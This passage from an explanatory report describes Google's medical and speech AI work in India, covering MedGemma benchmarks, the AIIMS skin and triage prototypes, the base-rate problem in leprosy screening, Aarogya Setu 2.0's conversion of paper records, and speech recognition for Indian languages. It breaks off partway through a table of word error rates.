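MedGemma combines an image encoder, MedSigLIP, with a Gemma language model that has had extra medical training. MedSigLIP is a neural network with about 400 million parameters that turns pictures into numbers. Google trained it on anonymised chest X-rays, skin photographs, eye images and tissue slides, according to its *MedGemma 1 model card*. Software resizes each picture to 896 by 896 pixels, and the encoder converts it into 256 tokens, which the language model processes along with the question. A health worker can therefore send a photograph of a pale patch on an arm with the note "six months, no itching" and get back a written list of possible diagnoses.

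The first versions, from 2025, had 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller needs about 8 gigabytes of memory, which a good desktop computer can provide, and the larger about 54. *MedGemma* (Golden and Pilgrim, 2025) presented lightweight open models as a way to make medical AI efficient and protect privacy.

Google released version 1.5 in January 2026, in the smaller size only. Its researchers left the image encoder unchanged and trained the language model further, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). The new training data included 605,732 chest X-rays with written reports from a large Indian hospital system, about 283,000 CT examples and 168,000 MRI examples from the United States, and 336,000 microscope slides of tissue. The training included distillation, in which the model learns to imitate the probabilities that stronger or more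 specialised "teacher" models assign to each possible next token. It also included reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The main new ability was reading three-dimensional scans. The encoder accepts only flat colour pictures, while a CT scan is a stack of slices with a far wider range of brightness than one colour channel can hold. The researchers' software selects up to 85 evenly spaced slices and stores three versions of each in the red, green and blue channels. Red covers the whole range from air to bone, green covers soft tissue, and blue covers a narrow band in which fresh bleeding in the brain stands out. The full 85 slices come to 21,760 tokens.

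### How the base model performs

Google compared the small versions of MedGemma with Qwen3 VL, a general-purpose open model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, and with its own much larger Gemini 3 Pro. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | MedGemma 1 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Qwen3 VL 4B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical exam questions (MedQA) | 64.4 | 69.1 | 76.8 | 95.1 |
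| Indian medical entrance exam questions (MedMCQA) | 55.7 | 59.8 | 63.7 | 86.1 |
| Questions about a patient's records | 67.6 | 89.6 | 87.3 | 95.2 |
| Skin conditions, multiple choice | 71.8 | 73.5 | 68.0 | 84.0 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease from photographs | 64.9 | 76.8 | 41.9 | 63.4 |
| Classifying MRI scans | 51.3 | 64.7 | 49.6 | 55.5 |
| Questions about medical research papers | 73.4 | 67.6 | 74.8 | 82.2 |

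The medical training helps much more with images than with text. Qwen3 VL, a general-purpose model, beats both small versions of MedGemma on the two exams. On eye photographs and MRI scans, MedGemma 1.5 beats even Gemini 3 Pro. On skin disease, MedGemma beats the other small model but scores more than ten points below Gemini. AIIMS therefore gives up some accuracy initially in exchange for a model it can modify and keep on its own computers.

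A few of the gains are smaller than they look. The questions about patients' records use invented records, and Google trained version 1.5, but not the first small version, on similar questions. The MRI test scans came from the same American chain of diagnostic centres as the training scans. The researchers also found that rewording a prompt sometimes changed the scores considerably, which matters in a clinic because users phrase questions differently.

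Google ran all these tests itself, on data it had kept out of the training. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reported that the first MedGemma models beat the ordinary Gemma 3 models by 15.5 to 18.1 per cent at classifying chest X-rays and by 2.6 to 10 per cent at answering questions about medical images. This is good evidence that the medical training worked, but it also comes from Google, and a hospital would want tests by people with no stake in the model.

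Google released MedGemma 2, a much stronger version of the model, on 3 December 2026. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents it as a model for building clinical tools on servers or offline devices. According to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026), the small version scores 82.3 per cent on the American exam questions, 13 points above MedGemma 1.5. It can also consult patients' records, calculate clinical scores and cite the guidelines it relied on. *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the larger version has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion for each token, which makes it faster to run.

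### IndusDerma and outpatient triage

The work at AIIMS became public in December 2025. In *Powering India's AI Progress* (2025), Google committed $400,000 to Indian health models based on MedGemma. As a first step, the Indian technology company Ajna Lens would work with AIIMS specialists on skin disease and triage. The skin application is now called IndusDerma.

In July Google described the AIIMS applications as successful, but gave no figures for accuracy or for the number of patients. The agenda for a workshop that Google Cloud (2026) held in the second quarter of the year describes them more modestly, as "proof-of-concept health apps". In late September Lobana visited AIIMS to discuss IndusDerma and a second application, Aarogyam, and the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported that both were still in development. As of early December, AIIMS and Google do not appear to have published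 accuracy figures for either. Google probably meant that the prototypes worked in demonstrations, not that doctors had come to rely on them.

There is a need for a tool like IndusDerma. OrissaPOST reported that Somesh Gupta, a professor of dermatology at AIIMS, argued for an earlier phone application, DermaAId, by citing studies in which general practitioners' diagnoses were 40 to 50 per cent accurate compared with those of dermatologists. A tool could help such doctors even if it were wrong fairly often, provided they could tell when to distrust it.

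An average accuracy figure for IndusDerma would not be enough to judge it, however, because good results on common rashes can hide failures on cancers, where mistakes are most dangerous. Marri (2024) tested another skin application, Aysa, whose first suggestion was right in 71 per cent of cases overall. It correctly identified 85.7 per cent of infestations such as scabies, but only 10 per cent of malignant tumours.

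Triage needs a different kind of test. A patient with a numb hand might belong in neurology, orthopaedics or, if leprosy has damaged the nerve, dermatology. Sending the patient to the wrong queue wastes a day, but missing a heart attack could be fatal, so the test should count dangerous errors separately. It should also measure whether patients reach the right doctor sooner than they did with the hospital's existing staff. Krithika Rangarajan, a radiologist who leads the AI team at AIIMS, told ThePrint that developers too often work in isolation, and that her team began by looking for inefficiencies in India's health programmes. As a result, the team is developing an application that estimates the risk of oral cancer and has tried it on almost 2,400 patients.

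### From photographs to a clinical trial

The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* warns against deploying the model without clinical fine-tuning. For a skin application, this starts with collecting photographs that resemble the cases the clinic will treat. For *DermaCon-IN*, for example, Madarkar, Madarkar and colleagues (2025) gathered 5,450 photographs of 2,993 patients at Indian outpatient clinics, with 245 diagnoses. A careful team would have at least two dermatologists label each photograph independently and discuss any disagreements, and would use a biopsy or laboratory test when the skin's appearance is not enough for a diagnosis.

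Fine-tuning is probably the easiest step. Each example consists of a photograph, a question and the correct answer. Google provides a ready-made notebook, linked from its *MedGemma model card*. Methods such as Low-Rank Adaptation reduce the computing power needed, and a small team with one powerful graphics card can do the work.

Many projects go wrong in testing. The Indian collection has nearly two photographs per patient. If the team divides the photographs at random, the same person's arm can end up in both the training set and the test set, and the model can score well by recognising the arm. The team therefore has to divide the photographs by patient. It should then test the model at another hospital, with different phones, lighting and patients.

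The test set also needs enough patients with each important disease. If it contains 50 leprosy patients and the model finds 45 of them, the measured rate is 90 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 78 and 97 per cent. If the model finds 450 out of 500, the range narrows to about 87 to 93 per cent.

After that, the hospital can run the model silently, recording its answers without showing them to doctors, and compare them with the doctors' own. The last step is a clinical trial in which some health workers use the tool and others do not. A trial can reveal problems that an accuracy test misses. According to Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 2,345 Americans to look up skin problems with or without an AI application. People who used it were better at naming the condition,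 but only modestly better at deciding what to do next. Since the AIIMS models are meant for patients as well as professionals, a trial should track what patients do after the diagnosis.

### Leprosy

Leprosy is a slow bacterial infection of the skin and nerves. Drugs cure it but cannot undo nerve damage, so early diagnosis is important. India officially eliminated it as a public health problem in 2005, meaning it had brought registered cases below one per 10,000 people. It still detected 91,783 cases in 2025–26, nearly half of them in five states (Jyoti, 2026, *Leprosy Lingers In India's Pockets; Govt Pushes Localised Strategy*). Cases among children and patients who already have disabilities suggest that the disease is still spreading and that doctors often find it late.

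AIIMS is a sensible place for the work. Dermatologists in India also treat leprosy and sexually transmitted infections, so both planned subjects are close to the skin application. But leprosy is much harder for a model to identify than most rashes, partly because the most useful sign, the numbness typical of a leprosy patch, does not show in a photograph. A doctor checks for it by touching the patch with a wisp of cotton. The patch can look like a fungal infection or early vitiligo, a harmless loss of pigment, and some patients have nerve damage but no patch. MedGemma accepts text, so a health worker could type in the result of the cotton test, but the model's answer would then depend on how well the worker examined the patient.

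Suitable pictures are scarce. The Indian collection has an average of about 12 patients per diagnosis, and fewer for the rarer ones. AIIMS may therefore have to borrow photographs from specialist leprosy hospitals. If most of the leprosy pictures come from those hospitals and most of the others from a clinic in Delhi, the model may learn to identify leprosy from the background, such as the wall behind the patient, rather than from the skin. It would then score very well on pictures from those sites but do worse elsewhere.

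Skin colour is another difficulty, because redness is harder to see on dark skin. Most public collections consist largely of lighter skin and concentrate on cancers and moles. *DermaCon-IN* cites earlier work in which accuracy fell by 30 to 40 per cent on darker skin. Google's additions to MedGemma 1.5 do little to address this. The new skin images include a set from a hospital in Japan and a public collection of close-up pictures of moles and other lesions, and Google does not describe any of the skin sets as Indian.

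### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a health department photographs the skin of one million people in a district where leprosy is fairly common, and 200 of them have it without knowing. That is 20 per 100,000, about three times the rate at which India detects new cases each year. Suppose also that the model finds 95 per cent of the people with leprosy (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95 per cent of those without it (its specificity).

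The model detects 190 of the 200 cases and misses 10. It also raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the other 999,800 people, which is 49,990 of them. Only 190 of the 50,180 alarms are correct, or about one in 264. If a doctor spends ten minutes on each alarm, the district needs almost 8,400 hours of doctors' time.

| Who is photographed | People | With leprosy | Specificity | Cases found | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
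|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the district | 1,000,000 | 200 | 95% | 190 | 49,990 | 0.4% |
| Everyone, with a better model | 1,000,000 | 200 | 99% | 190 | 9,998 | 1.9% |
| Clinic patients with a suspicious patch | 10,000 | 200 | 95% | 190 | 490 | 28% |

Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here. The model in the first row is 95 per cent accurate, but a program that always answered "no leprosy" would be 99.98 per cent accurate and miss every case. Changing who is examined helps more than improving the model. When health workers photograph only people with a suspicious patch, more than a quarter of the alarms are correct, and a cotton test on the spot would rule out many of the false ones. However, people who have not noticed a patch, or who hide it, are not examined or counted.

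In December 2025 Google cited an estimate that AI-assisted screening could save the Indian public about 390 billion rupees a year, or 12 per cent of out-of-pocket health spending. Follow-up visits for false alarms would reduce any saving, especially for a disease as rare as leprosy, where the reduction would be large. Google did not explain how the estimate treated these visits.

A false alarm for leprosy also does more harm than one for eczema. Until 2019, several Indian marriage laws let a person divorce a spouse for having the disease. If a village health worker's phone shows the word "leprosy" in front of neighbours, it could do lasting damage even if a doctor rules the disease out a week later. It would be better for the application to recommend a visit to the skin clinic and leave the diagnosis to the doctor.

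### Sexual and reproductive health

Google has not listed the conditions that this work will cover. It could include infections, contraception, pregnancy and infertility, and photographs are of limited use for most of these. Chlamydia often has no symptoms, and a doctor needs a laboratory test to confirm syphilis or HIV. For many of these conditions, the model would mainly give written advice, the area where MedGemma has the smallest advantage over general models.

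The training data are also unusually sensitive. Few patients want a hospital to keep photographs of their genitals, and those who refuse may differ from those who agree. People too embarrassed to visit a clinic are missing from its records, but they are the most likely to consult a phone app. In many Indian households several people share a phone, so a husband or parent could read a stored conversation about an infection or an abortion.

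A model with good general medical knowledge may still give bad advice in India, because the law differs. Indian law generally allows abortion up to 20 weeks with one doctor's agreement, and up to 24 weeks for certain groups of women with the agreement of two. A model that has learned mostly from American text could easily get this wrong. The age of consent in India is 18, and anyone who learns of a sexual offence against someone younger must report it, so developers have to decide what the application should do when a 17-year-old asks about a pregnancy test. India also bans doctors from revealing the sex of a fetus, because of a long history of sex-selective abortion. If the finished model accepts ultrasound images, AIIMS will have to make sure it refuses requests to identify the sex, though a developer with the weights could probably retrain it to comply.

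### India's rules for medical software

India treats software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose, monitor or treat disease. The main law is the Medical Devices Rules of 2017, which the government extended to software in 2020. The rules put devices in four classes, from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). State authorities license manufacturers of devices in classes A and B, and the national regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation, licenses those in C and D. A company whose device has no approved equivalent generally needs the regulator's permission for a clinical study before it can sell the device.

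Whether an application counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker declares. An application that suggests a diagnosis of leprosy fits the definition well, but one that only tells patients which queue to join is a less certain case, even though its mistakes can be serious. MedGemma is a starting point for developers, who can use it for any purpose that complies with Google's terms. Whoever turns the model into a product would therefore normally need to obtain the licence. If AIIMS releases a leprosy model and a startup builds an application with it, the startup would need the licence, though it may know much less than AIIMS about how the model fails.

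The regulator published draft guidance on medical software in October 2025. The Indian Council of Medical Research had issued ethical guidelines for AI in health in 2023, which call for testing and human oversight but are not legally binding. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers patients' data, but under rules the government issued in November 2025, most of the Act's duties were not due to take effect until May 2027. The Act has no separate category for sensitive information, so it gives a record of a sexually transmitted infection the same basic protection as a delivery address. A separate 2017 law protects the confidentiality of a person's HIV status.

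### Releasing the models to developers

AIIMS plans to share the new models with Indian developers. The best argument for sharing them is that few other institutions could produce them. A startup cannot easily gather thousands of expertly labelled photographs of leprosy, and a public hospital that has done so with patients' help has good reason to share the benefit. Developers could add languages that AIIMS has no time to add, or make a version that works in a village without internet access. Google's *How Visilant is expanding access to eye care for India* describes a company already building smartphone eye screening with MedGemma, mainly to find cataracts. Open weights also let independent researchers test the models, which is valuable when most published results come from the people who made them.

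The objections are strongest for sexual health. Language models sometimes repeat parts of their training text, so a model trained on doctors' notes could reveal something about a patient even after the hospital has removed the names. AIIMS also could not recall a faulty version after publishing its weights, because copies stay wherever people have saved them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for everybody in an afternoon. Small developers are also most tempted to skip trials in real clinics, the step that protects patients.

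These objections are weaker for leprosy than for sexual health. A leprosy model trained on anonymised close-up photographs carries a small privacy risk, and AIIMS could reasonably publish it with its test results for each skin tone and each similar-looking disease. For sexual health, keeping the weights at AIIMS and letting approved developers send questions to the model there would be safer, at least until researchers have tried to extract patients' details from it. Developers would then lose some of the advantages of an open model, including offline use.

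A published model may still go unused. On AIKosh, the government's platform for models and data, *MedGemma-4b-it* listed 1,775 views and 26 downloads for one version of MedGemma, although developers can also get that version elsewhere. Google promised in December 2025 that the results of the skin and triage work would be available to others too. A year later, AIIMS does not appear to have released either model.

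The arrival of MedGemma 2 could delay the work further. Google has not said which version AIIMS is using, but a team that has fine-tuned MedGemma 1.5 would have to repeat the training and testing to benefit from the new model, because the small tables of weights that Low-Rank Adaptation produces work only with the model they were trained with. The team could reuse its labelled photographs, which are the most expensive part.

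## Aarogya Setu 2.0, the public health record app

Aarogya Setu 2.0 is a phone app that lets people in India keep their medical records and share them with hospitals. The name means "bridge to health". The National Health Authority, the government body in charge of India's digital health systems, built the app. The health minister, Jagat Prakash Nadda, launched it on 29 June 2026, two weeks before the Bengaluru event. The app uses Gemma 4, Google's general-purpose open model, and a free Google program called the Medical Data Toolkit to turn pictures of medical reports into entries that a computer can search and compare. This is a more limited role than diagnosis, which is the aim of the AIIMS models.

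Many of the app's features need no language model. The Press Information Bureau's *Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission* (2026) lists hospital registration by QR code, appointments, a search for blood supplies and data from fitness trackers. According to The Hitavada's *Nadda launches Aarogya Setu 2.0 application* (2026), the app shows a family's remaining public insurance cover and lets one person manage relatives' health profiles.

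The government released the first Aarogya Setu in April 2020 to trace the contacts of people with COVID-19. Phones with the app exchanged codes over Bluetooth when near each other and recorded their location, so that officials could warn people who had been close to an infected person. After the pandemic, the IT ministry handed the app to the National Health Authority, Onmanorama (2026) reported.

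### Health accounts and consent

The app is one way to access the Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission, a network that the government started in September 2021 to connect hospitals, laboratories, pharmacies and insurers. Each patient has an Ayushman Bharat Health Account (ABHA) with a 14-digit number. The network mainly finds records and passes them on, while the hospital or laboratory that created a record keeps it.

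Suppose a woman from Patna sees a heart specialist in Delhi. The specialist's software requests her earlier records, and the request appears on her phone. She can approve or refuse it on a screen called "My Consent", according to Angel One, a stockbroker that covered the launch. If she approves, the hospital in Patna sends the records. Her consent expires after a set time, and she can withdraw it sooner to stop further sharing, though the specialist will already have read whatever arrived.

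By July 2026 the network had linked about 1.04 billion records to 930 million accounts, or only 1.1 records per account. Somebody who has had diabetes for ten years may have forty laboratory reports on paper and one or none of them in the account. More digital records from laboratories would help, but by June the government's incentive scheme had paid laboratories and pharmacies less than 30 million rupees, compared with more than a billion for hospitals. Patients could add many of the missing records by photographing their paper reports, if the software reads them correctly.

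### What the toolkit and Gemma 4 each do

The Medical Data Toolkit converts a PDF or photograph of a medical report into a Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) record that follows India's version of the standard. FHIR is an international format with a fixed place for the patient, test, result, unit and date. Hospital software needs this format because it cannot plot results on a chart directly from a photograph.

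The toolkit doesn't include a language model. Google Health's *Medical Data Toolkit*, the page that accompanies the code, tells developers to connect any model that can extract medical data from PDFs and images. Aarogya Setu 2.0 uses Gemma 4. According to Google's *Bringing AI to India’s digital health infrastructure* (2026), the model and toolkit together identify the type of record and extract the test names, methods and results. The toolkit then uses fixed rules to convert this information to FHIR.

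The toolkit Google published is narrower than what it first described in December 2025, when it spoke of converting millions of unstructured records, including doctors' clinical and progress notes. The toolkit handles only laboratory and diagnostic reports and does not support handwriting, which rules out many Indian prescriptions. The toolkit's page mentions prescriptions as a document type the software can recognise, but not as one it can convert. A patient may still be able to keep a prescription in the app as a picture. The Authority could also have written its own extension for prescriptions, though it does not appear to have announced one.

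### One blood test, from paper to record

Suppose a man photographs a printed blood test report. One line gives his fasting plasma glucose as 126 milligrams per decilitre, the threshold for diagnosing diabetes. The table follows that line through the public version of the toolkit, though the Authority may have changed some of the steps.

| Step | Who or what does it | Correct result | Possible error |
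|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | The patient | A clear image of every page | Glare hides a digit, or a page is missing |
| Sorting | Gemma 4 and the toolkit | "Laboratory report" | The software takes it for another kind of document |
| Reading | Gemma 4, filling in a form that the toolkit supplies | Glucose, 126, mg/dL | 126 becomes 120, or the number comes from the next row |
| Coding | The toolkit's reference tables | The code for fasting glucose | The code for glucose at any time of day |
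| Conversion | The toolkit's fixed rules | A valid FHIR record | An earlier mistake passes through unchanged |
| Filing | The patient and the app | An entry in his own profile | An entry in his wife's profile |

The coding step is hard because laboratories name the same test in many ways. The toolkit uses LOINC, an international catalogue with separate codes for different tests, such as glucose in blood and glucose in urine. The model first identifies the substance, here glucose. A reference table that the developer prepares in advance supplies the other details, such as the type of sample. The toolkit also ignores word order when comparing names, so "glucose fasting plasma" and "fasting plasma glucose" can lead to the same code, and it can match names that contain some misread letters. According to Prokerala's *Health Minister JP Nadda launches Aarogya Setu 2.0, digital solution for clinics*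 (2026), Nadda launched a list of common LOINC codes for India on the same day as the app.

The worst mistakes are the believable ones. If the man's fasting glucose of 126 milligrams per decilitre were recorded as 1,260, anybody would question it, but 120 looks ordinary and would move him out of the diabetic range. If the word "fasting" is lost during coding, the correct number may be compared with the wrong threshold, because doctors use 200 for a sample taken at any time of day. Some laboratories would print the same result as 7.0 millimoles per litre, and a chart that ignored the unit would show his blood sugar falling by 94 per cent.

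Fixed rules help with part of this because they always give the same output for the same input, and a programmer can trace a fault to a particular line. But they cannot detect that a properly formatted 120 was 126 on the paper. The obvious safeguard is to show the patient the photograph beside the extracted values before saving them, and to keep the photograph for the doctor. Google and the Authority do not appear to have said whether the app does this.

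Neither of them has explained another step, the app's "AI-driven health insights", which combine uploaded reports with records from the network to show trends. Google says that Gemma 4 reads reports, but does not say that it writes these insights. If another model writes them, that model would need a separate test.

### Accuracy and use so far

Google Health says the toolkit achieves high accuracy but gives no figures, and the Authority does not appear to have published any for the app by early December. The closest public figures come from Eka Care, an Indian health-record company that tested its own product. On its *Lab report* page, the best of three sets of scores for reading laboratory reports averages 0.94 out of 1. If that meant 94 per cent of the fields were correct, a report with ten tests and five fields for each would contain about three errors. Most would probably be harmless,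 such as a misspelt method. A useful test of Aarogya Setu would therefore count the reports with at least one error that could change a doctor's decision, and include reports that were creased or photographed in bad light.

There are no good figures for how many people use the new app. The *Aarogya Setu* page on AppGoblin, an app-tracking site, lists about 189 million Android installations since 2020, but nearly all date from the pandemic. The site recorded only about 31,000 in a four-week period before the relaunch.

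Officials usually cite the QR-code service rather than the app. It had handled 250 million outpatient registrations by 7 August, according to ANI's *India Hits 25 Cr OPD Registrations via ABHA Scan Service* (2026), and nearly 400,000 patients were using it each day. A study by the Indian Institute of Health Management Research found that it cut waiting times from about an hour to between two and five minutes. Patients can scan the code with any approved health record app, so this large benefit does not depend on Aarogya Setu 2.0. The total on 18 June was 232.1 million, so the service added about 358,000 registrations a day over the following seven weeks. These figures show no sign of a jump after the launch, although seven weeks is a short time.

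In September the government was still trying to recruit users. Andaman Sheekha (2026), a newspaper in the Andaman Islands, carried an appeal for people to use the app. The health ministry also discussed how to get more people to adopt ABHA health accounts, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre push for wider adoption of ABHA accounts* (2026).

### The privacy dispute, then and now

In 2020 the government presented the first app as "privacy-first". The Press Information Bureau (2020) said that personal data would stay encrypted on the phone until a medical need arose. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, called the app "a privacy minefield" that collected too much data for purposes too loosely defined, and said it could lead to permanent mass surveillance (The Weekend Leader, *Digital watchdog raises privacy concerns over Aarogya Setu app*, 2020). The IT minister,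 Ravi Shankar Prasad, told reporters that the app's privacy protection was "robust", NDTV reported. The dispute intensified in May, when the home ministry ordered employers to make all their staff use the app. The ministry softened the order about two weeks later.

That month the IT ministry (MeitY) issued the *Aarogya Setu Data Access and Knowledge Sharing Protocol, 2020*, which limited collection to data that was "necessary and proportionate" for a health response. Scroll.in's *Aarogya Setu data will be used only for health purposes* reported a storage limit of 180 days. The ministry later told parliament that it had ended contact tracing and deleted the data, according to The Hindu. The Foundation learned through a freedom-of-information request that the government had discontinued the protocol by June 2022. If the government's account is accurate, the surveillance that the group feared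 did not become permanent. But the group's complaint that the app's purposes were loosely defined looks fair in hindsight, since the app that people installed for an emergency now has a different use.

The new version drops contact tracing and asks for consent each time a hospital requests a record. It also holds far more intimate information. A record of an HIV test or a miscarriage stays sensitive for life, unlike a list of the phones that came near a user's in April 2020.

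Officials now rely mainly on the design of the network. The Press Information Bureau says that no central government server stores all the data, because each record stays with the hospital, laboratory or insurer that created it. This is reassuring about hospital records but leaves open where patients' uploads are stored. A laboratory that printed a report in 2014 may have no digital copy, so a patient's photograph of it must be stored on the patient's phone or on someone else's server. An early version of the network's rules, the National Digital Health Mission's *Health Data Management Policy*, also provided for storage at central, state and hospital level, with as little as possible at each.

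The government also wants to use the data for research. The Press Information Bureau describes linked records as a "goldmine for public health research and policy" and says the data are anonymised. Even without names, a village, an age and a rare disease may be enough to identify someone. The consent screen covers the sharing of a patient's own records, but officials have not described a similar choice about research.

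Recent criticism is aimed at the law more than at the app. In *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law*, Chakravarty (2026) objected to the state's power to process personal data without consent. The digital rights group SFLC.in reviewed health apps' privacy policies in *The BTS (Behind the Screens) of Privacy Policies* and found that the network's policy lets users withdraw consent and object to disclosure. But the government can change a policy more easily than an act of parliament, so the gap in the law matters even if the app works as officials describe.

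### Running the model without Google

Because Gemma 4 is open, the Authority can run it on government computers without sending medical records to Google, but it is unclear whether it does. The photograph probably leaves the phone, although Google says the model and toolkit are "built into" the app, because Google distributes the toolkit as a container, a package of software meant for servers and ordinary computers. Google Health lists Google's cloud, virtual machines and local computers among the places where developers can run the toolkit. The Authority does not appear to have said which it uses.

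Other parts of an app can also send data to Google. Exodus Privacy's *Aarogya Setu* (April 2022), a scan of version 2.0.1, which predates the 2026 app despite its number, found Google's code for usage statistics and crash reports. Such code would not normally transmit a blood test, but its presence in the older version is a reason for a privacy check of the 2026 app to cover more than the language model.

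The Authority depends on Google, but only to a fairly small degree. Google cannot take back the copy of Gemma 4 that the Authority already has, and the toolkit's licence lets anybody modify it, for instance to add prescriptions. But only Google makes new versions of Gemma, and it decides which languages and kinds of image they handle well. If a future version performs poorly, the Authority can connect the toolkit to another company's model, after testing it again on Indian reports. The records it has already converted would not need to change, because no single supplier owns FHIR.

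## Gemini Live in more than 25 Indian languages

Gemini Live lets users have spoken conversations with Google's Gemini app and interrupt its answers. Speech suits people who read little or find Indian scripts awkward to type. In October 2024, Google's *Bringing AI to every Indian across our products* reported that more people used voice search in India each month than in any other country.

### From sound to answer

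Suppose a man in Varanasi says "kal saat baje doctor ka appointment hai" ("there's a doctor's appointment at seven tomorrow") and asks when he should leave home. The older kind of voice assistant would run three programs in sequence to answer him. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, a language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads it aloud.

*SraVaani 1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recogniser of this kind from the Indian Institute of Science. Every 10 milliseconds, the software measures the strength of the sound in 128 frequency bands. It merges each group of eight successive measurements into one unit covering 80 milliseconds, and a neural network predicts text from the sequence of units. The network's output is made up of 5,000 possible tokens, which were produced by byte-pair encoding and are shared by all the Indian scripts in its training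 data.

If the recogniser transcribes "saat" (seven) as "aath" (eight), the language model receives only the wrong text, and its answer gives the man a departure time an hour too late. The text also omits his tone of voice, and the delays of the three programs add up. But the chain is easy to repair, because developers can read the text to find where a mistake began, and they can replace the recogniser alone when somebody makes a better one for his language.

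A native-audio model takes in sound directly. An encoder turns the recording into tokens, much as MedGemma's encoder does with photographs, and the model produces further tokens that software turns back into speech. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* describes a model of this type that switches between languages without changing settings. Such a model can use a hesitation or a worried tone. It can still mistake seven for eight, and the error is harder to trace because a transcript on the screen may differ from how the model interpreted the sound.

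Google replaced these models quickly in 2026. In March it introduced Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which it calls "inherently multilingual" in *Search Live comes to more Indian languages* (2026). Gemini 4 Live followed in early December and responds more than three times faster than its predecessor, according to Webindia123's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live, Live Translate* (2026). A separate model released with it translates speech in over 70 languages.

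### What "supports" means

In 2024 Gemini Live worked in nine Indian languages: Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. By July 2026 Google gave the total as "25" or "over 25", so it had added at least 16. Of the new languages, it named only Sanskrit, Bhojpuri and Maithili, and it does not appear to have published a full list. India's 2011 census counted about 51 million speakers of Bhojpuri and 13.6 million of Maithili, but fewer than 25,000 people who gave Sanskrit as their mother tongue.

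Google said that Gemini Live could converse in the new languages "in voice and text". A Bhojpuri speaker, for example, should be able to talk or type in Bhojpuri and get an answer in the same language. Google gave no error rates, so it is unclear how well the app works in these languages.

The word also covers different languages in different Google products. In June, Gangwar (2026) reported in *The Gemini app's mic just got a major upgrade for multilingual users* that the app's microphone button, used to dictate requests, accepted more than 70 languages. In August, Google's documentation for developers who build on its live voice service listed only Hindi, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Indian English and the Bengali of Bangladesh. A version from March had a longer list that included Maithili, Konkani, Odia, Punjabi and Sindhi. The two lists may describe different models, but a startup planning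 a Maithili phone service could not assume from the July announcement that Google's developer service would handle the language.

### Project Vaani

Speech recognisers learn from transcribed recordings, and most Indian languages have very few. Project Vaani (*vaani* means "speech") is an effort by the Indian Institute of Science, its technology park ARTPARK and Google to collect more. People who nominally share a language can speak very differently a few hundred kilometres apart, so Vaani plans its recordings by location rather than from the usual list of languages.

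*VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that local coordinators in each district recruit at least 800 people aged 20 to 70, with equal numbers of men and women. They show each person a series of photographs, some of local scenes, and ask for whatever comes to mind in the language the person speaks at home. This works for people who cannot read and for languages with no script. Each person may contribute up to 15 minutes, so 800 speakers can provide at most 200 hours, roughly what the project collected in most districts. People from the same district then transcribe 5 to 10 per cent of the recordings.

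The project covered 165 districts in two phases and recorded 31,255 hours of speech from 158,441 people, an average of just under 12 minutes each. Transcribers have written out 2,043 of those hours. The researchers count 105 languages, while Google gave 109 in July without explaining the difference.

Either number makes the coverage sound more even than it is. A few large languages account for most of the recordings, and India has about 800 districts. SraVaani combined Vaani with other public collections and had more than 1,000 hours of transcribed speech for each of 13 languages, but less than one hour for each of 24 others.

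SraVaani is also the best example of what can be done with the data. The researchers first trained the network to identify hidden stretches of untranscribed Vaani speech. They then trained it to match 11.8 million recordings with the photographs that had prompted them, which gave it some information about meaning without any transcripts. They used transcribed speech only in the last stage. SraVaani now covers 65 languages and dialects, including 44 that none of the three rival systems they tested officially supported.

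Anyone may download the Vaani data and use it commercially. Several of the project's researchers work at Google DeepMind. Google presents Vaani as part of its effort to add languages but has not said whether it used the recordings to train Gemini Live.

### Word error rate

Researchers usually score a recogniser by its word error rate. They compare its output with a correct transcript and count the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). They then divide the total by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

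word error rate = (S + D + I) / N × 100

The sentence about the doctor has seven words. If the recogniser writes "kal aath baje doctor appointment hai", it has substituted "aath" for "saat" and left out "ka" ("of"), so the rate is 2/7, or 29 per cent. Both mistakes count the same, although the missing "ka" is harmless and the wrong hour could make the man miss his appointment. The rate can pass 100 per cent if the recogniser adds many words that nobody said.

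The correct transcript is a matter of judgement. Hindi speakers may write "doctor" and "appointment" in either the Latin alphabet or Devanagari. If the recogniser and the transcriber use different scripts for these words, a simple scoring program counts two more substitutions and the error rate doubles to 57 per cent. For the Hindi test in *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026), three people transcribed each of 5,050 recordings. Their versions differed 75.5 per cent of the time, even after software had removed punctuation and annotations. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error rate of 19.0 per cent against the most favourable single set of transcripts, but 12.3 per cent when the scoring accepted wording from any of the three. About a third of its apparent errors were therefore acceptable alternatives.

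### Results for large and small languages

In the broadest recent test, *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) recorded unscripted phone conversations by 36,691 people in 15 languages. They used the recordings to test 14 speech recognition systems, allowing for different spellings. The table gives the word error rates, in per cent, of two Gemini models, a commercial Indian system and an open Indian one.

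| Language | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Sarvam Audio | IndicConformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 6.0 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 8.2 |
| Bengali | 8.5 | 12.6 | 6.1 | 10.7 |
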